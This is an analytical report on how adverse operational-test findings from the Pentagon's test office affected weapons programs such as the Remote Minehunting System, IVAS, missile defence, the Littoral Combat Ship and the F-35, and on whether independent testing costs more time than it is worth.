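The finding had more influence on what happened during the delay. According to DOT&E, the redesign addressed its earlier report as well as the two crash investigations. The Navy also planned the second evaluation to cover most of the issues in that report, including the waived items and the tests it had not conducted. Without the report, the Navy might have fixed the causes of the crashes but done much less about reliability.

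### The Remote Minehunting System

The Remote Minehunting System was an uncrewed vehicle that towed a sonar just below the surface so its mother ship could stay out of the minefield. The Navy intended it for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that carries interchangeable equipment. The vehicle had to average 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission.

Testers calculate this average by dividing the hours of operation by the number of failures, so a program office can raise it by counting more hours or fewer failures. After trials in 2013, the Navy reported 192.5 hours. DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same trials, even though it counted only failures that the ship's crew could not fully repair. DOT&E found that the Navy had included time spent analysing data after the vehicle was out of the water and had missed several critical failures. The Navy nevertheless decided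 that the vehicle had met its reliability goal.

The decisive trial was a technical evaluation held from April to August 2015 as a rehearsal for the operational test. The Navy operated four vehicles from the USS *Independence*. Together they completed about five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of what the Navy had planned for one ship. Support boats had to tow a vehicle to port six times because the ship could not recover it.

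Including results from the previous autumn and winter, the vehicle's total was 25 failures in 568 hours, or one every 22.7 hours. A vehicle that met the requirement would have failed seven or eight times, and the difference was much too large to be due to chance. The Navy's own preliminary estimate had fallen to 39 hours between failures, which was also clearly short of the requirement.

Michael Gilmore, the test office's director, warned the Pentagon's acquisition chief on 3 August, before the operational test, that reliability had stopped improving nearly a decade earlier. He said the program was unlikely to produce an effective and suitable system without fundamental change. The Navy owned ten vehicles at the time and was preparing to order more.

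The memo leaked to the press within weeks. John McCain and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, quoted it in a letter, obtained by USNI News (2015), to the acquisition chief and the Navy's leaders. They asked the Navy to study alternatives before moving on to operational testing and production. McCain also published a report on the program that criticised its "artificial, even implausible" test conditions (Navy Times, 2015).

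The Navy ordered an independent review in September. DOT&E later wrote that the Navy was responding to the senators' letter. Navy officials instead cited the vehicle's poor performance in the technical evaluation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senator McCain*. The evaluation and the letter came too close together for the timing to show which mattered more.

In February 2016 the Navy accepted the reviewers' advice to stop buying the vehicle. The Pentagon formally cancelled the program in March, after ten of a planned 44 to 54 vehicles had been delivered. A senior official put the saving at $750 million, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin’s Remote Minehunting System Cancelled*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, told USNI News (2016) that most of the trouble came from maintenance and from connecting the vehicle to the ship's other equipment, and that the system found mines faster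 than required. It may have done so while it was working, but it worked for very few hours.

The Navy concluded from the review that shore-based tests had made the vehicle seem more mature than it was. The cancellation did not give the fleet a working minehunter. The Navy turned to other uncrewed craft, and the operational test of the ship's minehunting equipment was delayed until 2020 at the earliest.

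### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was an Army headset that Microsoft developed from its commercial HoloLens. It combined night vision with a display that overlaid maps, other soldiers' positions and the view from a rifle sight on what the wearer saw. The Army intended it for more than 100,000 soldiers, under a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion. The program used the middle-tier pathway, and in December 2020 the Pentagon's acquisition chief allowed it to buy up to 10,000 headsets on condition that it fixed the problems found so far.

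The main test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022, under a plan the test office had approved. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also shot on three firing ranges, day and night, with each set of equipment.

The company did better on its missions with the old equipment than with IVAS. On a range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours. Three missions are too few for a precise comparison, and the test office wrote a year later that it could not determine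 whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because that version was not representative of the one the Army meant to produce. But the results from the missions and firing ranges and the soldiers' complaints were all unfavourable to IVAS.

Soldiers had already reported nausea and headaches in tests the year before. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general had warned that the Army had not defined how much soldier acceptance would be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) quotes the inspector general's estimate that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use.

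House appropriators cut $400 million for IVAS headsets while they waited for the operational evaluation, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Cut $400 Million For IVAS Procurement, Cite ‘Production Viability’ Questions*. Fox News reported that after the results came out, Congress refused the Army's request for the $400 million and provided about a tenth as much to improve the design. The Army planned a lighter, more comfortable version, IVAS 1.2, for full-rate production.

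GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, found that the redesign, version 1.2, had not adequately fixed the poor performance in low light or the weight on the helmet. In April 2025 the Army let Microsoft transfer the contract to the defence technology company Anduril, cancelled the operational assessment of version 1.2, and gave up plans to produce any version of IVAS.

Meanwhile, the Army had gone on to acquire nearly all of the first 10,000 headsets. About half were an intermediate version, 1.1, that it never operationally tested. GAO reports that these headsets are obsolete and will stay in storage. It estimates the program's cost at $1.8 billion.

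The Army is now trying again with Soldier Borne Mission Command, a program meant to add AI and links to drones. Anduril advertises its design as drawing on 260,000 hours of soldiers' experience with IVAS (Seck, 2026, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*). Army Rangers tried the company's first prototypes in the summer of 2026. Anduril expects tests of a revised design to begin in early 2027 and says a production award could come in fiscal year 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The Army had not yet cleared the Rangers' comments for publication.

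### Which conditions mattered?

| Program | Purchases when the finding came | Decision still open | Ally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | 146 of 614 ordered, 64 delivered | Third annual batch | Secretary of Defense | Cancelled within days of the evaluation |
| V-22 Osprey | About four years of low-rate production, 458 planned | Full-rate production | None prominent before the December crash | Redesigned and approved in 2005 |
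| Remote Minehunting System | 10 of 44 to 54 delivered | More low-rate production | McCain and Reed | Cancelled in 2016 |
| IVAS | Up to 10,000 authorised, over 100,000 soldiers to equip | Purchases beyond the first 10,000 | Congressional appropriators | Redesigned, then abandoned in 2025 |

**Timing.** The military had committed to less than a quarter of the planned guns, minehunters and headsets when the findings came. This fits the hypothesis, but the Sergeant York gun was in its fourth year of production and had already cost $1.8 billion. It seems to matter more that someone still had a buying decision to make and, ideally, had withheld the money until the results were in. Weinberger withheld it for the gun, and House appropriators did so for the headset. The test had much less effect on purchases that officials had already approved, and most of the 10,000 headsets were built and then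 stored in a warehouse.

Simple findings may be more likely to persuade officials. "It fails every 23 hours and the requirement is 75" and "it makes soldiers sick" are easy to understand. "Effective but not suitable" is harder, and the Marine Corps could answer it with a more favourable verdict based on the same numbers. However, very bad weapons tend to produce simple findings, so the severity of the faults may have persuaded officials, rather than the simplicity of the findings.

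The test office reached much the same conclusion about the minehunter twice, and the finding was no simpler the second time. It estimated reliability at 31.3 hours in 2013, and the Navy carried on. After it estimated about 25 hours in 2015, the program ended within eight months. By then the memo had leaked, two powerful senators had taken it up, and the Navy's own estimate had dropped below the requirement. The drop in the Navy's estimate may have been as important as the other two changes, since the Navy could no longer answer the test office with a better number.

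All four findings became public, so these cases cannot show what happens when a finding stays secret. Leaks helped publicise the minehunter's results. The Army had marked the full IVAS report as controlled information, and the public learned of its contents from a summary in the press. House appropriators withheld money for IVAS even before anyone had published the results.

**Allies.** This condition has the best support. In the three programs that ended, someone with power over the money or the program took the test seriously. No one with comparable power championed the Osprey's adverse report, and the schedule changed only after a second fatal crash. But four cases are thin evidence, and powerful people may prefer to support findings that are already likely to prevail.

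The cases suggest that the effect of adverse findings also depends on whether the military had something else to use, which the hypothesis leaves out. Soldiers already had better night-vision goggles than IVAS, the Sergeant York was barely an improvement on other air defences, and the Navy still had older minehunting ships. But the Osprey promised major gains in range, speed and payload over the helicopters it would replace, which gave the Marine Corps a strong reason to repair it instead of giving it up.

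These four cases were chosen because a program changed after an adverse finding, so they cannot show how often that happens. They also cannot show that the conditions are sufficient to change a program, since the same conditions may have been present in programs that went ahead regardless.

The selection also misses much of the good that testing may do. A program manager who knows that a hard test is coming has a reason to fix faults first, and those faults may never appear in a report to Congress. This influence is sometimes recorded. After an early trial of the Osprey in 1994, the test office raised concerns about the force of the air its rotors push down in a hover. The Federation of American Scientists' *V-22 Osprey* records that, partly in response, the Navy made a limited assessment of the problem the following year. This involved no cancellation or delay, so a list of programs stopped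 by bad tests would omit it.

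## When have programs gone ahead despite adverse findings?

The ground-based missile defence fielded in 2004, the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, and the F-35 fighter are three of the Pentagon's best-known programs. Each went ahead even though the test office had reported serious problems or had too little evidence to judge it. These three are not a fair sample, since people mostly remember the programs that ran into trouble. Some weapons also served well after a bad report, as the Predator drone did.

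Critics often say that officials overrode the testers in such cases, but "overrode" can mean four different things. Suppose the Army's hypothetical carrier breaks down every 300 miles in its operational test, short of the required 500, and the Army buys it anyway.

- Officials may have accepted the risk for a stated reason. They agree that the carrier is unreliable, but war looks likely and the old carrier is worse.
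- Concurrency may have settled the matter in advance. If the Army already owns 1,500 of its 2,000 carriers when the test ends, the finding can lead to repairs but can hardly stop the purchase.
- The Army may have lowered the requirement to 300 miles, so that the carrier passes.
- Officials may have ignored the finding and gone on buying without answering it.

Officials who openly accept a risk have to identify the fault and explain why they consider it acceptable, so others can check their reasoning later. In the other three cases, they may never have to give a reason.

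### Ground-based missile defence

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. Crews launch an interceptor from a silo in Alaska or California. In space, the interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that homes in on the incoming warhead with an infrared sensor and destroys it by colliding with it.

In 2002 the Secretary of Defense gave the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the missile defence system, unusual freedom to set its own milestones. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the purpose was to deploy new defences against limited attacks "as soon as technologically possible". President George W. Bush ordered deployment that December, six days after a kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in a test. The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004.

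When Bush gave the order, the system had hit its target in five of eight tests, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021). In the next two tests, after fielding had begun, the interceptor did not launch. An interceptor of the operational design first hit a target in September 2006. Defense Tech's *Score one for missile defense* (2006) quoted an analyst who called it the first intercept of any kind in nearly four years. The table adds a successful test in December 2023 to the agency's list.

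| Period | Tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The agency's headline figure in 2021 was 12 successes in 19 attempts, but its own list shows 11 hits and 8 failures. Counting the two interceptors in a 2019 test separately and leaving out the failed launch of December 2004, when an intercept was not an objective, gives the headline figure. American Machinist's *US Missile Defense Reports Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) called the December 2023 hit the program's 13th, consistent with that count.

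Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, pointed out that the official record mixes prototypes with interceptors like those in the silos. Separating them is sensible, and it favors the agency because the prototypes hit their targets in five of ten tests through February 2005, while later interceptors hit in seven of ten. But ten tests are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent and equally difficult, the 80% confidence interval for the later interceptors' true success rate would run from about 45% to 88%.

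The tests also left out many conditions that a real attack might involve, such as targets in darkness, a wide range of closing speeds and several interceptors fired at one target, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016). The appendix warns that computer models are a poor guide to conditions that no flight test has covered. The agency did not try to hit a target of intercontinental range until May 2017, when the interceptor hit it. Burns (2017) described the plans for that test shortly beforehand in *US plans first test of ICBM intercept, with North Korea on mind*.

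According to DOT&E, the system's first operational flight test was in March 2019, about 15 years after fielding. The military launched two interceptors at one target. The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?* reported GAO's finding that the military had postponed this test several times over 13 years.

For years the test office could not say how likely the system was to work. In the Department of Defense's *2014 Report to Congress on the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, the office wrote that the system had some capability against small numbers of simple missiles from North Korea or Iran. But it added that "a quantitative assessment is currently not possible", that the interceptors' reliability was low, and that tests were still revealing new ways for them to fail. Testers could not fire enough interceptors to measure the success rate directly, so they needed simulations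 to cover the conditions they had not tested, but they could not trust the simulations without more flight data.

Supporters of early fielding still had a reasonable case. The alternative in 2004 was no defence against long-range missiles, so even a poor system might save a city. Silos and radars take years to build, and a government that waited for a full test program might have had nothing ready by the time an enemy had a working missile.

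Crews can also fire several interceptors at each missile. The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* reports that the military adopted a plan to fire at least two after mixed results with the kill vehicle. If each interceptor hits with probability p, and one miss does not make another more likely, the chance that at least one of n interceptors hits is:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

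If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, two give a 91% chance and four give 99%. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently, but those of the same design may share a fault. If a flaw in the guidance software makes every interceptor miss in 15% of attacks, the chance of success cannot exceed 85%, however many the crew fires. Realistic and varied tests are the main way to find such faults, so the argument that firing more interceptors makes up for individual misses is weakest for a system that has had few such tests.

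The decision to field the system comes closest to a reasoned acceptance of risk. Officials knew about the failed tests, Bush called the first capabilities modest, and the government gave the threat as its reason. Not every later decision fits that description. The agency began installing a newer kill vehicle before it had hit a target, and the new model then missed in both of its 2010 tests. By that stage, the program was going ahead in large part because of concurrency, the practice of fielding a system while still developing it.

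North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so in hindsight there was time for much more testing, though officials in 2002 could not have known that. When the missile flew, the interceptors were at least in place, and one had hit an intercontinental-range target five weeks earlier.

The later record shows that the test office was right to doubt the interceptors' reliability, since those that failed in 2010 and 2013 were much like the ones on duty. The agency was also right that the basic method can work. The test office's wording has since become more favourable, and by March 2026 DOT&E wrote that the system had demonstrated that it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all its supporting sensors were working.

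Nobody can yet tell how well the interceptor system would do against a larger or cleverer attack. In fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole missile defence system. The test office says it cannot fully assess the system's effectiveness without that simulation. In December 2024 the office rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests, though the agency has since found money for one replacement test ship and part of a second. The Pentagon abandoned a redesigned kill vehicle in 2019, and *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems delayed the next interceptor by 18 months.

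### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy wanted the Littoral Combat Ship to be fast and to work in shallow coastal waters. Interchangeable sets of equipment, called "mission packages", were supposed to let the same ship fight small boats, hunt mines or chase submarines. Two shipyards built different versions, the steel-hulled Freedom and the aluminium, three-hulled Independence.

*Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, an early assessment from about 2006, called the test strategy inappropriate for the Navy's plan to buy at least 15 ships by fiscal year 2009. It also reported high risks in crewing, survivability and making the ship's systems work together. The Navy put the ship in its lowest survivability category, and DOT&E wrote that a ship hit by a weapon would probably lose much of its ability to carry out its mission.

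The Navy continued to buy Littoral Combat Ships. By December 2016 it had eight in commission, and the test office's director, Michael Gilmore, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the program had not shown effective fighting ability in any of its three missions. In *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, Gilmore (2016) described ships that broke down often and crews too small to repair them. One ship was fully ready for surface combat during only 24% of its 2015 test period. The Navy required a ship to complete a 30-day mission without a critical failure, but Gilmore put the chance of this near zero.

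DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) and Associated Mission Modules* found that an LCS with the first mine-clearing package would have "little or no operational capability" to clear mines to the standard commanders needed. The package relied on an uncrewed minehunter that the Navy abandoned in 2016.

The Navy replied that the test office was judging the ship against the wrong standard. DefenceTalk's *Littoral combat ships survival in an attack questioned* reports that the Navy accused Gilmore of misstating the requirements. gCaptain's *Littoral Combat Ship USS Fort Worth Found Vulnerable to Attack* quotes a statement that analysis "shows the ship meets its survivability requirements". The Navy had never asked for a ship that could absorb hits like a destroyer, which would have cost far more.

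Gilmore told the senators he agreed that nobody should hold the ship to a destroyer's standard, but said he had found no evidence that it would be effective or survivable even in the missions the Navy designed it for. The Navy's objection also does not rebut the findings on reliability, because the 30-day mission was the Navy's own requirement.

The low survivability standard made sense under the Navy's original plan, in which the ship would stay out of danger while uncrewed boats and aircraft went forward to find and attack the enemy. But the Department of Defense told Congress in its *Unclassified Report on the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* that the ship had few of the features the early plan assumed. Once the distant uncrewed craft had dropped out of the plan, the ship itself would have to go closer to the enemy, and the low standard no longer had the same justification.

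The Navy responded by relaxing the standard further. Six years after the Navy received the first ships, GAO found that it had lowered several requirements for survivability and firepower and removed some design features. To compensate, the Navy was changing how it planned to use the ships. Gilmore noted that some of the new plans kept them close to destroyers and cruisers for protection, although the Navy had promoted the ship as a way to free those larger vessels for other work.

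The Littoral Combat Ship is mainly a case of a lowered requirement, but the handling of its air defences looks more like ignoring a problem. The Navy indefinitely postponed a live-fire test of the Independence version's defences because models predicted that they would perform poorly. It decided not to test the missile defences on the early Freedom ships because it planned to replace those defences, but it meant to deploy many of the ships before doing so.

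The findings did have some effect on purchases. In February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel limited the program to 32 ships instead of 52 until the Navy developed more survivable alternatives. The Navy eventually bought 35. It had expected the ships to serve for about 25 years, but by the end of 2023 it had retired seven. The youngest, USS *Sioux City*, had served for less than five years. The Navy cited the cost of repairing a faulty gear in the Freedom version's propulsion system and the cancellation of the submarine-hunting package.

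The retirements show that the test office was largely right about reliability, although the gear problem was a specific defect that Gilmore had not singled out in his testimony. He was too hopeful about the submarine-hunting package, which he said had shown some promise in early tests.

The Navy has a better case for its mine-clearing package. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that Independence-class ships with the package, along with other equipment, could replace the ageing minehunters in the Middle East. If the package works well enough for that role, the Navy was right to persist with it.

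DOT&E says it still cannot tell, because the Navy fielded two of the package's airborne systems in fiscal year 2016 without an operational test and has not since supplied sufficient data from the fleet. The Navy does not intend to run the remaining trials. The record on surface combat is also unclear to outsiders, because DOT&E's 2020 evaluation is classified. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* had reported that the Navy believed a later version of that package would meet the original requirements.

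### The F-35 and concurrency

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and many allies fly in three versions. It first flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon approved the first production batch the following year, when flight testing had barely begun. Officials expected computer design tools to catch most faults before the aircraft flew. They also wanted to replace fighters that were wearing out, and steady orders usually let a factory build more cheaply.

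Concurrency is expensive when testers find a fault late, because the services must repair every aircraft they have already received. If the factory delivers 150 aircraft a year, finding a fault two years later means repairing 300 more. In 2013 GAO reported that the program office expected to spend about $1.7 billion on repairs and changes to aircraft from the first ten production batches. Frank Kendall, a senior acquisition official, had called the early start to production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

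The repair bill alone does not prove him right, because it was less than half a percent of the roughly $400 billion that the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing and buying the aircraft, and a slower start might have cost more. But the repair estimate covered only early aircraft and could not account for the effects of flying fighters that lacked important capabilities for years.

The F-35's operational test took much longer than planned. The Pentagon had hoped to approve full-rate production in 2019, but the test office required trials in the Joint Simulation Environment because test ranges cannot reproduce the most advanced threats. In the simulator, pilots in linked cockpits fly against simulated enemy aircraft and air defences. The services had bought the F-35 to fight in heavily defended areas, so they had little basis for arguing that the trials used the wrong threats.

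Defense One (2024) reported that the F-35 had to complete 64 scored combat scenarios in a simulator. Technical problems and the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the scenarios until September 2023. As the law on operational testing requires, the simulator supplemented the test flights rather than replacing them.

Deliveries continued while the verdict was delayed. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the services and foreign customers had received more than 990 aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. All of them officially came from low-rate production, which the law allowed because its 10 percent threshold is not a cap.

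The test office had delivered its classified report the month before. According to The War Zone's *F-35 Cleared For Full-Rate Production 17 Years After Its First Flight*, acquisition chief William LaPlante called the F-35 "stable and agile" and said the program had met the legal requirements. In Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full Rate Production*, the head of the program office said his team could now focus on the aircraft's future instead of its past.

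Yet the services were refusing new aircraft when the approval came, midway through a pause of nearly a year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* adds that every engine delivered in 2023 was late.

The F-35 is the clearest example of concurrency making a decision irreversible. An adverse report in 2024 could have delayed the formal approval or prompted more repairs, but the Pentagon no longer had a realistic choice about whether to have an F-35 fleet, because the fleet already existed and older fighters were leaving service.

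The pause came from Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade that gives the aircraft new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. The factory had started installing the new hardware before its software worked. The services eventually agreed to take the aircraft with a cut-down version of the software, which disabled some combat functions that older F-35s had. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) testified to Congress that concurrency was the "most critical challenge" for the wider modernisation effort.

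By the end of September 2025, the American services had received 812 F-35s, 158 of them with new hardware for the delayed upgrade. In its latest public assessment, DOT&E found that none of those 158 was capable of combat and that no F-35 had gained any new combat capability during the fiscal year.

The latest software release for the older aircraft also had problems. The program had planned three iterations of it and needed at least 13. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it that year, many about functions that had worked in earlier releases. Engineers expect to finish checking the simulator's updated model of the aircraft in early fiscal year 2027, and further simulator trials cannot begin until they do.

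These results show that the long-standing warnings about concurrency were right, at least for the upgrade. They are weaker evidence about the 654 American aircraft with older hardware, which units do fly operationally. The services can also cite Israel's use of its F-35s against Iran in June 2025. Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft, which suggests that the basic design is effective against that kind of opponent. The simulator trials examined whether it would survive against Chinese air defences, but the results are classified. The test office has stronger evidence for its findings on upkeep, since the fleet still falls short of the services' own requirements.

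The Air Force now plans a similar overlap in replacing the B-52 bomber's engines. It would order engines and modifications for 51 of the 74 aircraft before operational testing ends in fiscal year 2032, including 17 before flight tests start. It defends this plan with a 2017 study that predicted large savings from buying in fewer, bigger batches. DOT&E wants the Air Force to make each of the four early contracts depend on flight-test results, but the first two will come before any such results unless the Air Force delays them.

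## Does independent testing cost more time than it is worth?

In its plan for the B-52, the Air Force treats waiting for test results as a drawback, and many people who develop and buy weapons see operational testing the same way. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reports that program offices and the senior acquisition officials above them have complained that testers impose undue requirements. POGO, which defends the test office, says the services and industry advocates call operational testing redundant and say it adds little. POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again* reports that the House Armed Services Committee told GAO to study how such testing "may unnecessarily increase schedule and cost" of major programs.

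### The critics' case

Operational testing comes late, when faults are already expensive to fix. GAO has often supported the testers, but in December 2025 it partly accepted this criticism. It wrote that traditional testing helps troops understand a weapon's limits but "does little to aid faster development and delivery".

Testers may also repeat earlier work. The Army's Joint Assault Bridge is a bridge-laying vehicle built on the Abrams tank chassis, and the Army hoped to save time by reusing the tank's live-fire data. GAO reports that the test office refused because the new vehicle had a different crew size and centre of gravity. The program office put the cost of preparing a vehicle for new live-fire tests at $7.2 million.

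Another complaint is that testers hold weapons to requirements that no longer matter. About a month before the operational test of the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, the Navy postponed adding the ability to search wide areas of ocean. It expected a better search system soon and did not want to pay to install the old one. The test office still reported that the aircraft could not do all the submarine hunting in the Navy's original plan. Navy officials thought this was unfair. The test office answered that the Navy had never changed the plan and that wide-area search was a key reason for buying the aircraft.

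The most serious objection to testing is that it keeps useful weapons from troops. Suppose soldiers in the Army's old carriers are dying from mines, and the new carrier has better armour but breaks down every 300 miles. The new carrier may still save lives. If the Army spends six months on further trials, some soldiers will die in the old carriers during that time, and their deaths will not appear in any test report.

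### Was the test office wrong about the Predator?

The critics' best example is the Predator, a slow drone that can fly for about 24 hours and send live video to commanders. In September 2001 the test office reported to Congress that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". Within weeks it was one of the best-known weapons of the war in Afghanistan. *The Little Predator That Could* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) quotes an Air Force general who had read the report and found it "very interesting, because it's working well with us".

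The test office had measured the Predator against a written requirement, and the aircraft missed much of it. It located targets poorly, its communications were ineffective, and it broke down too often. It could not stay over the target long enough when it flew from a base 400 miles away. Its pictures were not good enough at the required distance of 30,000 feet, so it would have to fly lower, where it was more vulnerable. It could not take off in rain, snow, fog or any other visible moisture. Inside Defense reported that the Air Force's own testers disagreed with the overall verdict and considered the program troubled but still effective and suitable enough.

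In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2001), Air Force officials told reporters that the Predator began in 1994 as a demonstration of new technology, and that the Air Force had the aircraft before anyone started to draft the requirement. They said the people who wrote the requirement had to estimate what such an aircraft might be able to do, and the testers then graded the Predator against those estimates. They also said the test took place more than a year before the briefing, with the original demonstration aircraft, and that the Air Force had since improved the engines and sensors.

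These are fair objections to the grade, but events in Afghanistan bore out several of the measurements. At least three Predators had crashed there by early 2002. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two of them iced up in cloud because the cameras could not get good pictures from above the weather and the crews had to fly lower. The satellite link sometimes broke and was hard to restore. By the end of October 2001, the Air Force had lost 19 of the about 60 Predators it had received since the program began. According to AccessWDUN, a news site, the test office had written that users worked around the known flaws, for example by keeping the aircraft on the ground unless the weather was perfect.

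However, the Predator's mission had changed. As a surveillance drone, it had to work out a target's coordinates so that others could attack the target, and its errors had run to hundreds of metres. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Air Force began fitting Predators with lasers that mark a target for other aircraft. Weapons that follow the laser do not need coordinates, so the errors no longer mattered much for that job. In Afghanistan, the military also sent the Predator's video straight to the crews of AC-130 gunships, who could study a target on the way and open fire when they arrived. The Air Force had also armed the drone, and in trials against old tanks, 12 of 16 missiles hit directly.

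So the finding was accurate for the aircraft tested and the job described in the requirement. But it was a poor guide to the Predator's value to a commander, who would compare it with satellite and spy-plane photographs that were often days old. The case is good evidence for the complaint about outdated requirements.

The Predator case is much weaker evidence that testing keeps weapons from troops. The Air Force had kept Predators deployed overseas since 1996, and a senior official pointed out at the Department of Defense briefing that DOT&E had not suggested that the military stop using them. The larger drone that followed, the MQ-9 Reaper, was also already in combat, in Afghanistan, when DOT&E reported in March 2009 that it was suitable, and effective at attacking targets. DOT&E could not yet judge how well it found targets, because the drone's radar was not ready.

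Thomas Christie became the test office's director two months before the Predator report. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), he wrote that the office should tell decision-makers what a system had shown it could do so far, instead of only grading it against its requirements at the end. Commanders might have learned from such a report on the Predator that they could rely on its video in clear weather but should distrust its coordinates.

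### How often do testers and programs clash?

One case cannot show how much time testing takes across the Pentagon. The most thorough review of the question is a 2015 GAO report that Congress requested. GAO counted 454 programs on the test office's oversight list in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and asked acquisition and test officials in the services to name every program that had had a significant dispute with the office. A dispute could concern a long wait for approval of a test plan, the size of a test, unwarranted costs, or how the office described the results. The officials named 42 programs, about 9% of the total.

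GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes in detail and concluded that the test office had valid concerns in all ten. It found that settling seven of them had only limited effects on cost or schedule. The other three affected cost or schedule so seriously that they needed, or might need, a decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

- The test office wanted to fire realistic anti-ship missiles at the defences of a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer. This is too dangerous with a crew aboard, so the Navy would have had to fit its new radar and combat system to an uncrewed ship. Early estimates put the added cost at $320 million to $470 million. The test office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million of this by moving the equipment to a later destroyer.
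- The office found that the Pentagon's ranges could not imitate the latest air defences well enough to test the F-35. A separate Pentagon study agreed, and the Secretary of Defense provided about $491 million for improvements. The money came from outside the F-35 program, and other aircraft were to use the improved ranges too.
- The Navy had agreed to set off an underwater explosion near its new aircraft carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, to see what the shock would break. It later wanted to wait for the second ship of the class, five to seven years later. Doing the test on the first ship could delay its deployment by one to six months.

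In the smaller disputes, it is hard to separate delays caused by the tester from delays with other causes. Officials developing a Marine Corps combat helmet reported about 12 months of delay and $2 million in extra costs, which they blamed partly on a new test standard from the test office. But the helmet had also failed its first test, and a later change in manufacturing had made it weaker.

In one dispute, the test office argued for a lower standard. The Air Force wanted a long-range radar that would run for 720 hours between critical failures. Before development began, the office warned that nobody had justified this figure and that the radar would probably miss it. The Air Force delayed its request for bids, reviewed the requirement, and reduced it to 495 hours. Air Force officials at first resented the interference but later agreed that the change would probably help.

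GAO relied on service officials to name the disputes, and they had every reason to mention their grievances, so the count of 42 probably leaves out few open disputes. But it does leave out programs that gave in early. Some managers who thought the test office was asking for too much may have accepted the extra trials because an argument would have taken longer. Counting formal refusals also leaves out some disagreements, because the office can hold up a plan without formally refusing it. The office approved 620 test plans and master plans in those five years and disapproved only 14 documents, but service officials told GAO that approval sometimes took too long, and that senior staff at the test office sometimes rejected plans their own juniors had accepted.

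GAO's ten cases also do not represent all disputes, as it acknowledged. Still, an earlier assessment in 2011 for the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who had less reason to favour the testers, similarly found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or delay. That year the test office looked at 78 programs and calculated that operational testing added about 1% to their total cost.

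### Do tests cause delays or find them?

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined why 115 programs ran late, most of them by at least six months and some by as much as 15 years. It separated problems in running a test, such as a missing target or faulty instruments, from faults that the test found in the weapon. Most programs were late for several reasons, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

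| Reason for delay | Programs affected, of 115 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational tests | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running tests | 26 | 23% |

Twenty-six programs had trouble running their tests, and all of them also had at least one other reason for delay. Sixteen were Navy programs, often because the Navy could not spare the ships or had no targets ready. Developmental tests found faults that contributed to delays in 70 programs, and operational tests found such faults in 49. Both counts include the 32 programs where both kinds of test found them.

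DOT&E concluded that people blame testing for delays caused by defects in the weapon. This is plausible, since the carrier's gearbox would overheat whether or not anyone tested it on a hill. But the office was studying its own work, and its method assumes that every fault it found was worth fixing. If the Air Force had held back the Predator until it could take off in fog, the study would have attributed the delay to a fault in the aircraft, while a critic would have blamed the requirement that it take off in fog.

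The study also counts programs, not months of delay. If trouble with a test delayed a program by two weeks and a failed engine delayed it by four years, each cause would add one program to its row of the table. In addition, a late production decision may not delay the delivery of equipment to troops. DOT&E recorded a slip of more than seven years in the Reaper's full-rate production decision but noted that this did not affect deliveries of the aircraft.

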